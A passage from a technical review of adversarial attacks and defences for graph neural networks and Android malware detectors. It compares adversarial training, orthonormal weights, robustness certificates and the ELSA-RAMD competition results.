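Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier studies of adversarial training, all of which used transductive learning, where the test nodes are part of the training graph. The robustness figures in these studies may therefore partly reflect how well the models memorised that graph. Four of the eight covered changes to features, alone or together with links. Gosch and colleagues instead used inductive learning, removing the validation and test nodes from the training graph and adding them back only for evaluation. Self-training is then fair, because the guessed labels belong to nodes that are not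 used for evaluation.

### Learning how far to trust the neighbours

A GCN always mixes neighbours in the same way, so adversarial training can change only how it reads the mixture. Gosch and colleagues got much better results from models that also learn how to mix. One of these, GPRGNN, first uses an ordinary neural network to turn each node's own features into class scores $H$. It then combines scores from different distances:

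$$\operatorname{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k\, \hat A^k H\Big), \qquad K = 10.$$

Here $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix from the GCN. The coefficient $\gamma_0$ weights a node's own scores, $\gamma_1$ weights those of its immediate surroundings, and so on. Training sets all eleven coefficients.

An example with invented numbers shows what this can do. A node's own features give it a margin of 0.4 in favour of the right class, its neighbours' average margin is 0.5, and the average two links away is 0.3. The attacker can either forge links that lower the neighbours' average to −0.6 or edit the node's features to lower its own margin to −0.6. For simplicity, each change leaves the other two values unchanged.

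| Change | Margin with coefficients 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | Margin with coefficients 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Forged links | −0.13 | 0.18 |
| Edited features of the node itself | 0.22 | −0.20 |

Training against forged links would favour the second set of coefficients, which resists such links with almost no loss of margin on clean data. But it is worse against edited features. Gosch and colleagues attacked only links, so we can't tell from their experiments whether the models they trained had this weakness.

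The learned coefficients are interpretable in a limited sense. They show how much weight the model gives to each distance, and the matrix $\sum_k \gamma_k \hat A^k$ shows how strongly any node influences any other. But the network that produces $H$ is still opaque, so the coefficients can't explain why a node's own features point to a particular class.

When the attacker had only a global budget, however, adversarial training led GPRGNN to learn coefficients that nearly ignored the links. Such a model resists forged links but gains little from the graph. Even a global budget of a few per cent lets the attacker replace all the links of many nodes, since most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three. Gosch and colleagues therefore designed an attack, LR-BCD, that also limits the changes at each node, usually to half its number of links. It goes through the possible changes from most to least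 valuable and accepts each one only if it fits within the global budget and the budgets of both end nodes. Models trained against this attack kept using the graph.

### What the training adds

The table gives percent accuracy on Citeseer, averaged over three data splits. The attacks could change up to 25% as many links as the test nodes had. "Adversarial training" means self-training combined with training against LR-BCD at a 20% budget. Soft-Median-GDC is one of the two defences that kept some advantage in the study of seven defences.

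| Model | Clean | Attack with limits per node | Attack with a global limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| GCN, self-training | 73.1 | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| GCN, adversarial training | 71.8 | 56.2 | 46.1 |
| GPRGNN | 74.2 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| GPRGNN, self-training | 73.7 | 63.7 | 57.6 |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 72.9 | 61.5 | 52.6 |

The best model lost less than four points under the first attack. Both attacks were adaptive, since they followed gradients through the defended model. But adversarial training accounts for only part of the gain. For GPRGNN, self-training added 12.9 points under the first attack, and adversarial training added another 6.4. For the GCN, adversarial training added less than two points beyond self-training, which is within the statistical uncertainty. Soft-Median-GDC had no self-training, so the comparison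 with it is somewhat unfair.

The pattern was similar on other graphs. On Cora-ML, the corresponding attack reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.5% to 48.5% and an adversarially trained GPRGNN's from 83.3% to 74.4%. On Squirrel, where linked nodes usually belong to different classes, the GCN's accuracy fell from 42.0% to 15.8%. The adversarially trained GPRGNN started lower, at 37.8%, but fell only to 33.8%.

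The large citation graph ogbn-arxiv gives a cleaner test of adversarial training because all its training nodes have labels, so self-training plays no role. On this graph, adversarial training doubled the number of changes an attacker needed to make GPRGNN perform worse than a network that ignores links. The training fit in 20 GB of memory. It didn't help every model in every test, and attacks that changed only 1% or 2% of the links were already very effective.

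### Graph transformers

A graph transformer lets every node use information from every other node, linked or not, and learns how much weight to give each. It gets information about the links from extra inputs, such as the number of steps between two nodes. These inputs make gradient attacks harder because they change in whole steps. For example, a new link can shorten a distance from three to two, with no values in between.

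Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, designed the first adaptive attacks for these models. They replace each input that the model computes from the graph, such as the distance between two nodes, with a version that matches the original on any real graph, varies continuously between real graphs, and takes little compute. For Graphormer, they give a link with probability $p$ a length of $1/p$. Two nodes that are three steps apart stay at distance 3 if the attack adds a direct link with probability 0.2, because that link has length 5. At a probability of 0.4, the link has length 2.5, and the model uses a value halfway between those it learned for distances of 2 and 3. At a probability of 1, the distance is 1.

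Foth and colleagues attacked five architectures by changing links or, in two sets of graphs from fake news research, by injecting nodes. The transformers were sometimes even more fragile than ordinary GNNs. In the injection tests, changing 2% of the links could halve a model's accuracy. Adversarial training with the new attacks substantially improved robustness, and the researchers conclude that transformers can become considerably more robust than ordinary GNNs because they are more flexible.

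The earlier results on Citeseer fit this. GAT, a GNN that learns how much attention to pay to each neighbour, kept only 29.4% accuracy under the attack with per-node limits, far less than the GCN. Adversarial training raised this to 53.7%. A model that learns which information to rely on may learn to rely on the wrong information from clean data, but it can also adapt more when training includes attacks. Neither study tested attacks that change features.

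### How far a feature change can spread

For continuous features, the inner step of adversarial training is simpler, because the attack can add a small matrix $\Delta$ to $X$ without rounding. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, extend this to the hidden values in every layer. They point out that any change to features, links or weights ends up changing these values. They report better robustness than earlier training methods, but a limit on changes to hidden values doesn't correspond to a number of changed features or links, so it is hard to say which attacks the model was trained to resist.

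Another approach limits the effect of $\Delta$ directly. In one layer of a GCN, before the non-linear function, a feature change has the effect

$$\hat A (X + \Delta) W - \hat A X W = \hat A\, \Delta\, W.$$

The usual non-linear functions never increase the distance between two inputs. The output of the layer therefore changes by at most

$$\|\hat A \Delta W\|_F \ \le\ \|\hat A\|_2 \ \|\Delta\|_F \ \|W\|_2 .$$

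The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the spectral norm $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The GCN's normalised matrix has $\|\hat A\|_2 = 1$, so only the weights can amplify a feature change. With two layers whose weights each have norm 3, a feature change of length 0.6 could grow to $3 \times 3 \times 0.6 = 5.4$, whereas with norms of 1 it stays at 0.6 or less.

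This gives a simple certificate. If a node's score vector changes by at most 0.6 in length, the difference between any two of its scores changes by at most $\sqrt2 \times 0.6 = 0.85$, so a prediction with a margin of 1 is safe. But for yes/no features, the bound quickly becomes useless as more of them are flipped. Flipping ten words changes the input by a length of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$, so the margin would have to exceed 4.5.

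The bound applies when the total change to all features is limited. If the attacker may change every node a little, the changes can add up at well-connected nodes. For example, if a hub has 49 neighbours with no other links, each neighbour has a weight of $1/\sqrt{50 \times 2} = 0.1$ in the hub's average. Shifting one feature by 0.1 at all 50 nodes then shifts the hub's averaged value by 0.49. *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) therefore includes a sum over walks through the graph in its bounds for whole GCNs. These bounds are looser for dense graphs, where a change can travel along more paths.

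### GCORN's orthonormal weights

Making the weights small isn't enough, because the margins could shrink along with them, as with Sec-SVM. Abbahaddou and colleagues' defence, GCORN, instead keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal. An orthonormal square matrix preserves the length of every vector, whereas an ordinary matrix might triple a change in one direction and shrink a useful signal in another to a third of its length.

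GCORN pushes its weights towards the nearest orthonormal matrix every time the network runs during training. In its simplest form, the correction is

$$W \leftarrow W\Big(I + \tfrac12\big(I - W^\top W\big)\Big).$$

If $W$ shrinks vectors in some direction to 0.8 of their length, one correction brings the factor to $0.8 \times (1 + 0.18) = 0.944$ and a second brings it to 0.995. The correction has a well-behaved gradient, so the network can be trained with it in place, and the computation it needs doesn't depend on the size of the graph. The correction suits the spectral norm in the derivation above better than the norms in the paper's own feature bounds, which can exceed 1 even for an orthonormal matrix.

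The table shows accuracy in percent after PGD changed the features. Parseval regularisation is an older method that encourages orthonormal weights by adding a penalty to the training loss.

| Graph | GCN | Parseval | GCORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 54.1 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
| Citeseer | 52.3 | 62.1 | 65.6 |
| PubMed | 66.1 | 68.9 | 72.3 |
| CS (co-authors) | 71.3 | 77.3 | 79.6 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 67.5 | 67.6 | 68.1 |

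GCORN had the highest accuracy in 18 of 20 feature tests, which also included random noise and Nettack. The older penalty achieved much of the same gain on several graphs, so having orthonormal weights seems to matter more than using GCORN's method to get them. There was almost no room for improvement on ogbn-arxiv.

PGD has access to the whole model, and nothing in GCORN hides gradients, so this is a more demanding test than a transferred attack. But on Cora, the larger of two random noise levels reduced the GCN's accuracy to 41.7%, well below its accuracy under PGD, so the PGD budget must have been fairly small or the search weak. The researchers also rescaled the features to make them continuous, so we can't infer from the results how many words an attacker would have to add to a paper, or how many fields to change in a profile.

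Abbahaddou and colleagues also estimate robustness by sampling random feature changes and counting how often the output moves by more than a set amount. GCORN also does best on this measure, but random sampling is a weak test of robustness to an attacker who searches for the rare change that works.

Against forged links, GCORN came first in eight of twelve tests. Against one poisoning attack on PubMed, it scored 71.8%, far below GNNGuard's 84.8%, though GNNGuard's record against adaptive attacks makes its figure hard to trust. None of these comparisons includes an adversarially trained GNN, so they can't show whether orthonormal weights are better than adversarial training. The feature attack comparisons also lack a label propagation baseline, which is needed to tell whether the features were still worth using after the attack.

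### Starting weights

If the size of the weights matters, their size before training might matter too. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, bound the effect of a feature attack of size $\epsilon$ on a GCN with $T$ layers after $t$ passes of training by

$$\epsilon \prod_{i=1}^{T}\Big(2^t \big\|W_0^{(i)}\big\| + 2^{t+1}\big\|W_*^{(i)}\big\|\Big)\sum_u \hat w_u ,$$

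where $W_0^{(i)}$ are the starting weights of layer $i$, $W_*^{(i)}$ are the weights that training is heading towards, and the last sum again counts walks. The bound grows with larger starting weights and longer training. The corresponding bound for changed links grows faster, because forged links affect every layer.

The bound is numerically meaningless after a realistic amount of training, since $2^{100}$ is about $10^{30}$. The factor of 2 comes from assuming that each step could double the distance between the current weights and the final ones. Successful training reduces this distance, and in the limit the starting weights matter only if they affect where training ends up. Ennadir and colleagues note that the bound grows much more slowly with a small learning rate, but it still grows.

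The experimental finding is therefore more useful than the theorem. The choice of starting weights changed robustness by up to 50% without lowering accuracy on clean data. This figure is the largest gap between alternatives, so it doesn't show how much someone who already uses a standard method would gain. But if two defences are trained with different starting weights or for different lengths of time, they may differ in robustness because of those choices rather than the defences themselves.

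### Three kinds of certificate

Bounds based on the size of the weights are loose because they must hold for every node at once. A certificate applies to one prediction at a time. The table compares three approaches.

| Certificate | Permitted changes | What it proves | What limits its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zügner and Günnemann (2019) | Yes/no features, with limits per node and overall | A GCN's prediction can't change; sometimes no answer | The nodes within reach of the target |
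| Sparse smoothing (2020) | A set number of added and deleted features or links | With high probability, the majority vote over noisy copies can't change | The number of times the model must run |
| GNNev (2025) | Features within set ranges, links within budgets | The prediction can't change, or an attack that changes it | The number of nodes and possible changes within reach |

The certificate that Zügner and Günnemann introduced in 2019 is the most relevant for changed features. As the first section explained, it checks more possibilities than the attacker really has. The extra ones arise because the method approximates the function that sets negative numbers to zero, which would otherwise create too many cases to check. If the permitted changes can move the function's input anywhere between −1 and 3, the method replaces the function with a triangle of possible outputs, bounded above by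 a straight line that rises from 0 at an input of −1 to 3 at an input of 3. At an input of 0, the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.75. For a two-layer GCN, the amount of computation depends more on the size of the target's two-link neighbourhood than on the total size of the graph.

Sparse smoothing, from *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020), works for any model because it needs only the model's predictions. The defender makes many noisy copies of the graph, classifies each and takes a majority vote. If an attacker adds a link, the noisy copies of the altered graph still overlap with the original's noisy copies, which limits how much the vote can shift.

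The noise that Gosch and colleagues used deletes each link with a probability of 0.6 and adds each missing one with a probability of 0.01. If an attacker forges one link, noisy copies of the clean graph lack it 99% of the time, and noisy copies of the attacked graph lack it 60% of the time. In the worst case, all the votes for the right class came from copies without the link, and its share of the votes falls to $0.60/0.99 = 0.61$ of its original value. The class therefore keeps its majority if it had more than 82.5% of the votes. By the same reasoning, it needs about 99% to withstand three forged links. The defender estimates these shares from samples. Gosch and colleagues used 100,000 and accepted a 5% risk of error.

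*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents GNNev, a program that checks predictions exactly, without the triangles or the noise. It writes the permitted changes and every layer of the network as constraints, then adds the constraint that some wrong class scores at least as high as the predicted one. A solver searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. Any it finds describe a working attack, and if none exist, the prediction is safe. GNNev is the first exact method for GNNs that take the mean or the maximum over neighbours, and it handles both added and deleted links.

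GNNev's feature budget gives each entry a range, and all entries can change within their ranges at once. This suits features such as transaction amounts but, like the $L_\infty$ norm in the first section, sets no useful limit on yes/no features.

An exact answer can also take a lot of computation. The encoding needs up to $5N^2D$ numerical variables, where $N$ is the number of nodes within reach of the target and $D$ is the sum of the layer widths, including the features. With 32 features, a hidden layer of 16 and two classes, that is up to 625,000 variables for 50 nodes and up to 62.5 million for 500. Liu and colleagues used GNNev on Cora, Citeseer, two fraud datasets from Amazon and Yelp, and two collections of molecules. On node classification tasks, it outperformed the previous exact tool in tests where links were deleted and the network summed over neighbours.

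### The distance between proofs and attacks

The next table gives the certified accuracy, in percent, from sparse smoothing on Citeseer. The first column of figures is the accuracy of the majority vote without an attack.

| Model | No changes | Any three added links | Any five deleted links |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 38.3 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| GPRGNN | 56.2 | 44.1 | 46.1 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 63.5 | 62.0 | 62.3 |
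| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 72.3 | 69.1 | 69.8 |

The GCN's certified accuracy is far below its accuracy under attack. It kept 54.7% accuracy when an attack with per-node limits changed 10% of the links, but fewer than 2% of its predictions are both correct and provably safe from three added links. Much of this gap comes from the noise used for certification, which cuts accuracy from 72.0% to 38.3% before any attack. The adversarially trained GPRGNN has a certified accuracy of 69.1%, close to the 70.1% it kept under attack. But these two figures are not lower and upper bounds on the same robust accuracy, because the first is for the majority vote with three added links and the second is for the original model with a quarter of the links changed.

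The high certified figures should also be compared with those of a model that ignores links. In a graph of 2,000 nodes, this noise gives each node about 20 random links and deletes most of its genuine ones. A model can only stay accurate on these noisy copies by relying mainly on each node's own features, and a model that used no links at all would be certified against any number of forged ones. The certificates for links don't cover an attacker who edits those features.

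Proofs and attacks are even harder to compare for feature changes. Abbahaddou and colleagues applied sparse smoothing to the features in Cora, and GCORN had higher certified accuracy than a GCN at every number of added and deleted features they tried. But their attacks changed continuous features, so the proofs and the attacks again cover different budgets. An exact verifier could close the gap for one model and one budget, as sorting the weights does for a linear detector. This is most likely to work for accounts with few connections. An account linked to a popular shop has thousands of the shop's other customers within two links, and a neighbourhood that large would probably produce far too many constraints to solve.

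## How do interpretation and adversarial training compare in the same test?

In a 2025 competition on Android malware, an interpretable detector built to resist attack and a neural network given light adversarial training did about equally well at the same false alarm rate. The winner, which combined two adversarially trained networks, did much better. But the competition's attack was probably too weak to show how the two approaches compare, and a study with a stronger attack did not include an interpretable model.

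### The 2025 competition

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), a research network, ran the ELSA-RAMD competition. Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and the organisers tested them on 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022. Each app had up to 1,461,078 Drebin-type yes/no features. A detector could flag at most 50 (1%) of the benign apps. The organisers ranked entries by the share of malicious apps they still caught after an attacker had changed up to 100 features. They also measured this share at 25 and 50 changes.

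The grey-box attacker knew the features and could make unlimited queries, each of which returned a malware score. The attacker used a genetic algorithm in which each candidate was a list of features to add or remove. The first lists were drawn from features of benign apps, and the attacker could only add features of certain types. The algorithm kept the lists that lowered the score most, mixed pairs of them, replaced random entries and repeated the process.

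Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues, who built the winning detector, DeepTrust, report the results below. They ran the tree ensembles and the three single networks, outside the competition. The last four columns show the percentage of malicious apps detected.

| Detector | False alarms (of 5,000) | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (linear) | 18 | 77.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
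| SVM-CB (linear) | 41 | 75.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Sec-SVM (linear, capped weights) | 22 | 75.4 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 5.4 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 6 | 73.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest | 20 | 54.4 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Network, ordinary training | 19 | 75.4 | 15.3 | 11.4 | 5.2 |
| wAdvNet (weak adversarial training) | 22 | 75.5 | 17.0 | 9.6 | 4.3 |
| SAdvNet (strong adversarial training) | 85 | 80.2 | 47.0 | 26.6 | 12.4 |
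| DeepTrust | 49 | 78.3 | 43.3 | 33.8 | 19.9 |

Capping the weights helped the linear detector. After 25 changes, Drebin caught six of the 1,250 malicious apps, while Sec-SVM, which caps the weights, caught 187. SVM-CB also limits weights, but only for features that are unstable over time, because its designers were concerned with ageing data rather than attackers.

Sec-SVM and wAdvNet provide the closest thing here to a direct comparison of interpretability and adversarial training. They raised the same number of false alarms and caught almost the same share of unaltered malware. Under attack, wAdvNet did two points better than Sec-SVM at 25 changes and one point worse at 50 and 100, but differences this small could be chance. Surprisingly, a network with no defence, though with a slightly different design, did as well as either.

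At 100 changes, DeepTrust missed 80% of the malware and Sec-SVM missed 95%. DeepTrust's designers advertise this difference as a "266%" improvement.

DeepTrust also used nearly all of the false alarms it was allowed, while Sec-SVM used less than half. This matters because a detector can become harder to evade just by flagging more apps. The toy app from the first section scores 0.8, and adding two features lowers its score to −0.1, which is enough to pass. If the defender lowers the threshold from 0 to −0.2, the detector still flags the app after both additions, even though its weights haven't changed. But it also wrongly flags every benign app that scores between −0.2 and 0. SAdvNet exceeded the cap with 85 false alarms, so we can't tell how much of its advantage over wAdvNet would remain at a stricter threshold.

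### Adversarial training with whole flips

Adversarial training usually takes a lot of computation because the defender has to attack each batch of examples before learning from it. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues adapted a faster method from image classification, which uses each batch $m$ times in a row and updates both the network and the attack each time. The attack is a vector $\delta$ with one entry per feature: 1 to switch the feature on, −1 to switch it off and 0 to leave it alone. Each repetition has four steps:

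1. Update the network's weights on the altered apps, $x + \delta$, with every entry forced back into the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each feature. Its sign shows whether switching the feature on or off should raise the loss.
3. Pick up to $k$ features that the attacker may change, usually those with the largest gradients, and add their signs to $\delta$.
4. If $\delta$ now has more than $k$ non-zero entries, reset randomly chosen ones to zero.

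Suppose $k = 2$ and three features have large gradients. The first is absent from the app and has a gradient of 0.9. The second is present and removable, with a gradient of −0.7. The third has the largest gradient in magnitude, −1.2, but the app can't work without it. The attack adds the first feature and removes the second. Each change switches a feature fully between 0 and 1, so the method avoids the rounding problem described in the third section. It still relies on gradients, which can be inaccurate estimates of the effect of a jump from 0 to 1.

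The researchers used ten repetitions and $k = 100$ for SAdvNet, and two repetitions and $k = 75$ for wAdvNet. They also softened SAdvNet's training labels by averaging each one with a random forest's score, so a malicious app that the forest scored at 0.7 had a target of 0.85 instead of 1. Stronger training attacks aren't always better, since in preliminary tests on a different network design, ten repetitions with a large $k$ could push detection of unaltered malware below 50%.

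### DeepTrust's cascade

DeepTrust consults its two networks in a fixed order. Let $s$ be SAdvNet's score for an app and $w$ be wAdvNet's. A third model, an isolation forest fitted to benign apps, gives a score $a$. The system returns one number:

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } s \ge 0.78,\\ w & \text{otherwise, if } w \ge 0.5 \text{ or } a \ge 0.5,\\ s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The system flags the app if $F(x) \ge 0.5$. When $w$ is below 0.5 and $a$ is at least 0.5, the system returns $w$ and the app passes, so a high $a$ presumably means the app looks like an ordinary benign one. Without the isolation forest, the cascade would flag every app that either network flags. The forest clears some borderline apps, those with $s$ between 0.5 and 0.78, which helps keep false alarms under the cap.

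The cascade's decision rule contains no randomness, although Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that it makes the decision space "unpredictable" for an attacker, who can't tell which network produced the score. An altered app passes if $w < 0.5$ and either $s < 0.5$ or both $s < 0.78$ and $a \ge 0.5$. Having to fool two networks makes an attack harder, but consulting them in sequence adds no further difficulty.

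The sequence does affect the attacker's search, as this invented example shows.

| Version of the app | $s$ | $w$ | Score returned | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| After 10 changes | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| After 20 changes | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| After 30 changes | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The first ten changes lower both networks' scores, but the returned score rises from 0.90 to 0.93 because the system switches from one network to the other. A genetic algorithm that keeps the lowest scores will tend to discard these changes, even though they lead towards a successful attack. The values in the last column fall at every step, so an attacker who could see them would have a much better guide.

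An adaptive test would therefore give the attacker both networks and minimise the higher of their scores within the budget:

$$\min_{x' \in \Omega(x),\ d(x,x') \le k} \ \max\big(s(x'),\, w(x')\big).$$

The attacker can follow gradients through both networks and ignore the isolation forest, which only gives apps an extra way to pass. It would be simpler to start by rerunning the competition's genetic algorithm with this objective. If detection at 100 changes stayed near 19.9%, the second network would be blocking attacks that fool the first. If it fell towards wAdvNet's 4.3%, most of the gain would have come from misleading the search. DeepTrust can't be easier to evade than wAdvNet alone, since every app that passes must fool wAdvNet, but a better attack might also lower wAdvNet's detection rate.

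The DeepTrust paper compares cascades with ensembles that average two networks' scores, and the cascades do better under attack. But those experiments used a looser limit on false alarms. The best cascade at 25 changes raised 83 false alarms, while the corresponding averaging ensemble raised 26. A cascade flags an app if either network does, so it will flag more benign apps as well as more malware.

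The paper's evidence that dissimilar networks make a better cascade comes from the same experiments, but two rows of its results may be swapped. A simple cascade flags everything its first network flags, so it can't raise fewer false alarms than that network, yet one cascade is listed with 60 false alarms and its first network with 78. Swapping that cascade's figures with those of the neighbouring cascade removes the contradiction. The most dissimilar pair would then no longer have the highest detection rate at 25 changes, and its gain of 5.8 percentage points over its first network would be no larger than that of a less dissimilar pair.

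A separate track of the competition attacked real apps. The attacker injected or obfuscated parts of each app, discarded any edit that broke it, and searched for the combination with the lowest score. The attack reduced the detection rate of DeepTrust, which was not an official entrant in this track, from 78.3% to 77.7%, and that of Sec-SVM from 75.4% to 11.7%. DeepTrust's training may have made it resistant to the edits that real apps allow, or the jumps in its score may have misled this search even more, since the attacker had to build a new app for every candidate. An adaptive attack on real apps could distinguish between these explanations.

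### A stronger attack on adversarially trained networks

*Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* tests eight Android malware detectors with *σ-binary*, the attack for yes/no features mentioned in the first section. The attacker had white-box access and knew about any added detector. All eight detectors used the same 10,000 features and the same collection of about 23,000 apps from 2011 to 2018.

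The number of changed features has no useful gradient, so σ-binary replaces it with

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to feature $i$ and $\sigma$ is a small constant. If $\sigma = 0.01$, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.96 of a feature and a change of 0.05 as 0.2. Minimising this sum favours a few large changes over many small ones, and large changes survive rounding better. To evade a detector as well as the classifier, the attack uses the penalty method from the fourth section. Once the search settles, it explores on both sides of the decision boundary for solutions that still work after rounding.

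The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. In the third column, the attacker didn't know about the detector. The study counted an app as caught if a detector rejected it.

| Defence | False positives (%) | Detector unknown, no limit | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | – | 94.75 | 100 | 100 |
| KDE (detector) | 5.53 | 91.75 | 93.07 | 100 | 100 |
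| DLA (detector) | 4.28 | 94.17 | 91.20 | 100 | 100 |
| DNN+ (detector) | 6.22 | 61.37 | 97.45 | 100 | 100 |
| ICNN (detector) | 10.63 | 97.91 | 94.75 | 100 | 100 |
| AT-rFGSM (adversarial training) | 6.45 | – | 51.35 | 92.01 | 99.45 |
| AT-MaxMA (adversarial training) | 9.61 | – | 23.32 | 65.17 | 96.62 |
| PAD-SMA (both) | 10.43 | 3.32 | 36.34 | 89.79 | 94.56 |

The four statistical detectors without adversarial training were almost useless against an attacker who knew about them. KDE and DLA look for unusual activity inside the network, DNN+ adds a class for outliers, and ICNN runs a second network on the app's features. None of them checks explanations, so their failure doesn't show that explanation-based detectors would fail too, although those in the sixth section did badly for similar reasons.

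Adversarial training made the network much harder to evade when the attacker could make only a few changes. A typical successful attack needed four changes against the undefended network and 30 against AT-MaxMA, which trains on a mixture of attacks. For PAD-SMA, non-adaptive tests were again misleading. It had kept more than 83% accuracy in earlier tests with 15 gradient attacks, and here it stopped nearly every attack that ignored its detector. But an adaptive attacker evaded PAD-SMA more often than it evaded AT-MaxMA at budgets of 10 and 50 changes.

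The figures for attacks without a limit are weaker evidence of how good a defence is. As the fifth section noted, no classifier can reliably catch malware whose features are almost identical to a benign app's, and an attacker with no limit may get that far. The few attacks that failed against PAD-SMA may have failed because of weaknesses in the search rather than the strength of the defence.

This study also suggests that the competition's attack was weak. In this study, 50 changes were always enough to fool an undefended network. In the competition, an ordinarily trained network still caught 11.4% of the malware after 50 changes and 5.2% after 100. The studies used different apps and feature lists, so the comparison isn't proof, but a gradient attack on the competition's networks would probably have found many evasions that the genetic algorithm missed.

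Sec-SVM or any other linear model would be a natural addition to the table. AT-MaxMA flags almost 10% of benign apps, three times as many as the undefended network, so part of its advantage may come from a stricter standard for what counts as clean. None of the eight detectors came close to the competition's limit of 1%.

### Training for stable explanations

In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) tried to make image classifiers robust by training them to keep their explanations stable when someone alters the image. They used explanation maps, $I(x,c)$, that divide the score for class $c$ among the regions of the image, so that each map's entries add up to that score (up to a constant factor).

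Such maps have a useful property. Suppose an attack changes the prediction from the right class $y$ to a wrong class $y'$. Let $D$ be the average change in the two classes' maps, where the change in a map is the sum of the absolute changes in its entries. Then

$$D = \tfrac12\big(\|I(x,y) - I(x',y)\|_1 + \|I(x,y') - I(x',y')\|_1\big) \ \ge\ \tfrac12\big(f_y(x) - f_{y'}(x)\big).$$

Each class's map sums to that class's score, so the map must change by at least as much as the score does. For the prediction to change, the two scores must swap order, so together they must move by at least the original gap between them. If the right class scores 5 and the wrong one 1, the gap is 4, so any attack that changes the prediction must change the two maps by at least 2 on average.

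This qualifies the finding in the sixth section that attackers can produce a wrong answer with a normal-looking map. Boopathy and colleagues point out that such attacks controlled the map for only one class, and they found it much harder to keep the maps for both classes stable. But the property doesn't by itself make a network robust, because doubling every score doubles both sides of the inequality without changing any prediction.

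The training method Int penalises the largest change in the interpretation maps that a small alteration to the image can cause. The defender doesn't know which wrong class an attacker will pick, so the penalty covers all of them, weighted by the probability the network assigns to each. A variant, Int2, searches for the alteration that most raises the ordinary loss, as adversarial training does, but uses it to penalise the resulting change in the maps. Neither method makes the network easier to interpret.

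The researchers compared both methods with adversarial training and with TRADES, a version of adversarial training that balances robustness against clean accuracy. The defended networks were trained with a perturbation budget of 0.3 for handwritten digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10's colour photographs. The researchers attacked with 200 steps of PGD. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Digits, no attack | Digits, 0.3 | Digits, 0.4 | Photos, no attack | Photos, 8/255 | Photos, 10/255 |
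|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 0 | 0 | 76.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Adversarial | 98.0 | 89.0 | 0 | 72.0 | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| TRADES | 97.0 | 88.5 | 0 | 76.5 | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Int | 95.0 | 79.0 | 14.0 | 73.5 | 27.0 | 21.0 |
| Int2 | 95.0 | 84.5 | 38.5 | 69.0 | 29.0 | 22.0 |
| Int2 with adversarial loss | 95.5 | 84.0 | 62.0 | 68.0 | 33.5 | 28.5 |

On digits, adversarial training did better up to the attack budget it was trained on, and the explanation-based methods did better beyond it. On photographs, the explanation-based methods were already ahead at the training budget. A version of Int that stabilised only the correct class's map kept just 12.5% accuracy on digits at a budget of 0.3, so stabilising the second map matters too.

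I would not put much weight on the photographs.

The test used only 200 images. Without an attack, the ordinary network classified 76.5% of them correctly, while networks of this type can exceed 95%, so the baselines may have been undertrained. The results for changes larger than those used in training aren't decisive either, because a defender who expects changes of 0.4 can train with changes of that size.

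Adversarial training also stabilises explanations, although it isn't designed to. Boopathy and colleagues separately attacked the digit networks, trying only to disrupt the map for the right class, again with a budget of 0.3. They then measured the correlation between the rankings of image regions in the original and disrupted maps, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was −0.09 for the ordinary network, 0.86 after adversarial training and 0.92 after Int2.

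### A filter and adversarial training on one graph

*Framework GNN-AID* (Lukyanov, Drobyshevskiy and colleagues, 2025) tested a similarity filter, adversarial training and gradient regularisation on the same graph, Cora. Gradient regularisation penalises a network if its output changes sharply in the direction that raises the loss most. The attacks were PGD, run after training, and CLGA, a poisoning attack that edits links without needing labels. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 15 runs.

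| Defence | No attack | PGD | CLGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 57 | 67 |
| Jaccard filter | 82 | 46 | 76 |
| Adversarial training | 88 | 78 | – |
| Gradient regularisation | 91 | 70 | – |
| Filter and adversarial training | 81 | 69 | 67 |
| Filter and gradient regularisation | 80 | 63 | 61 |

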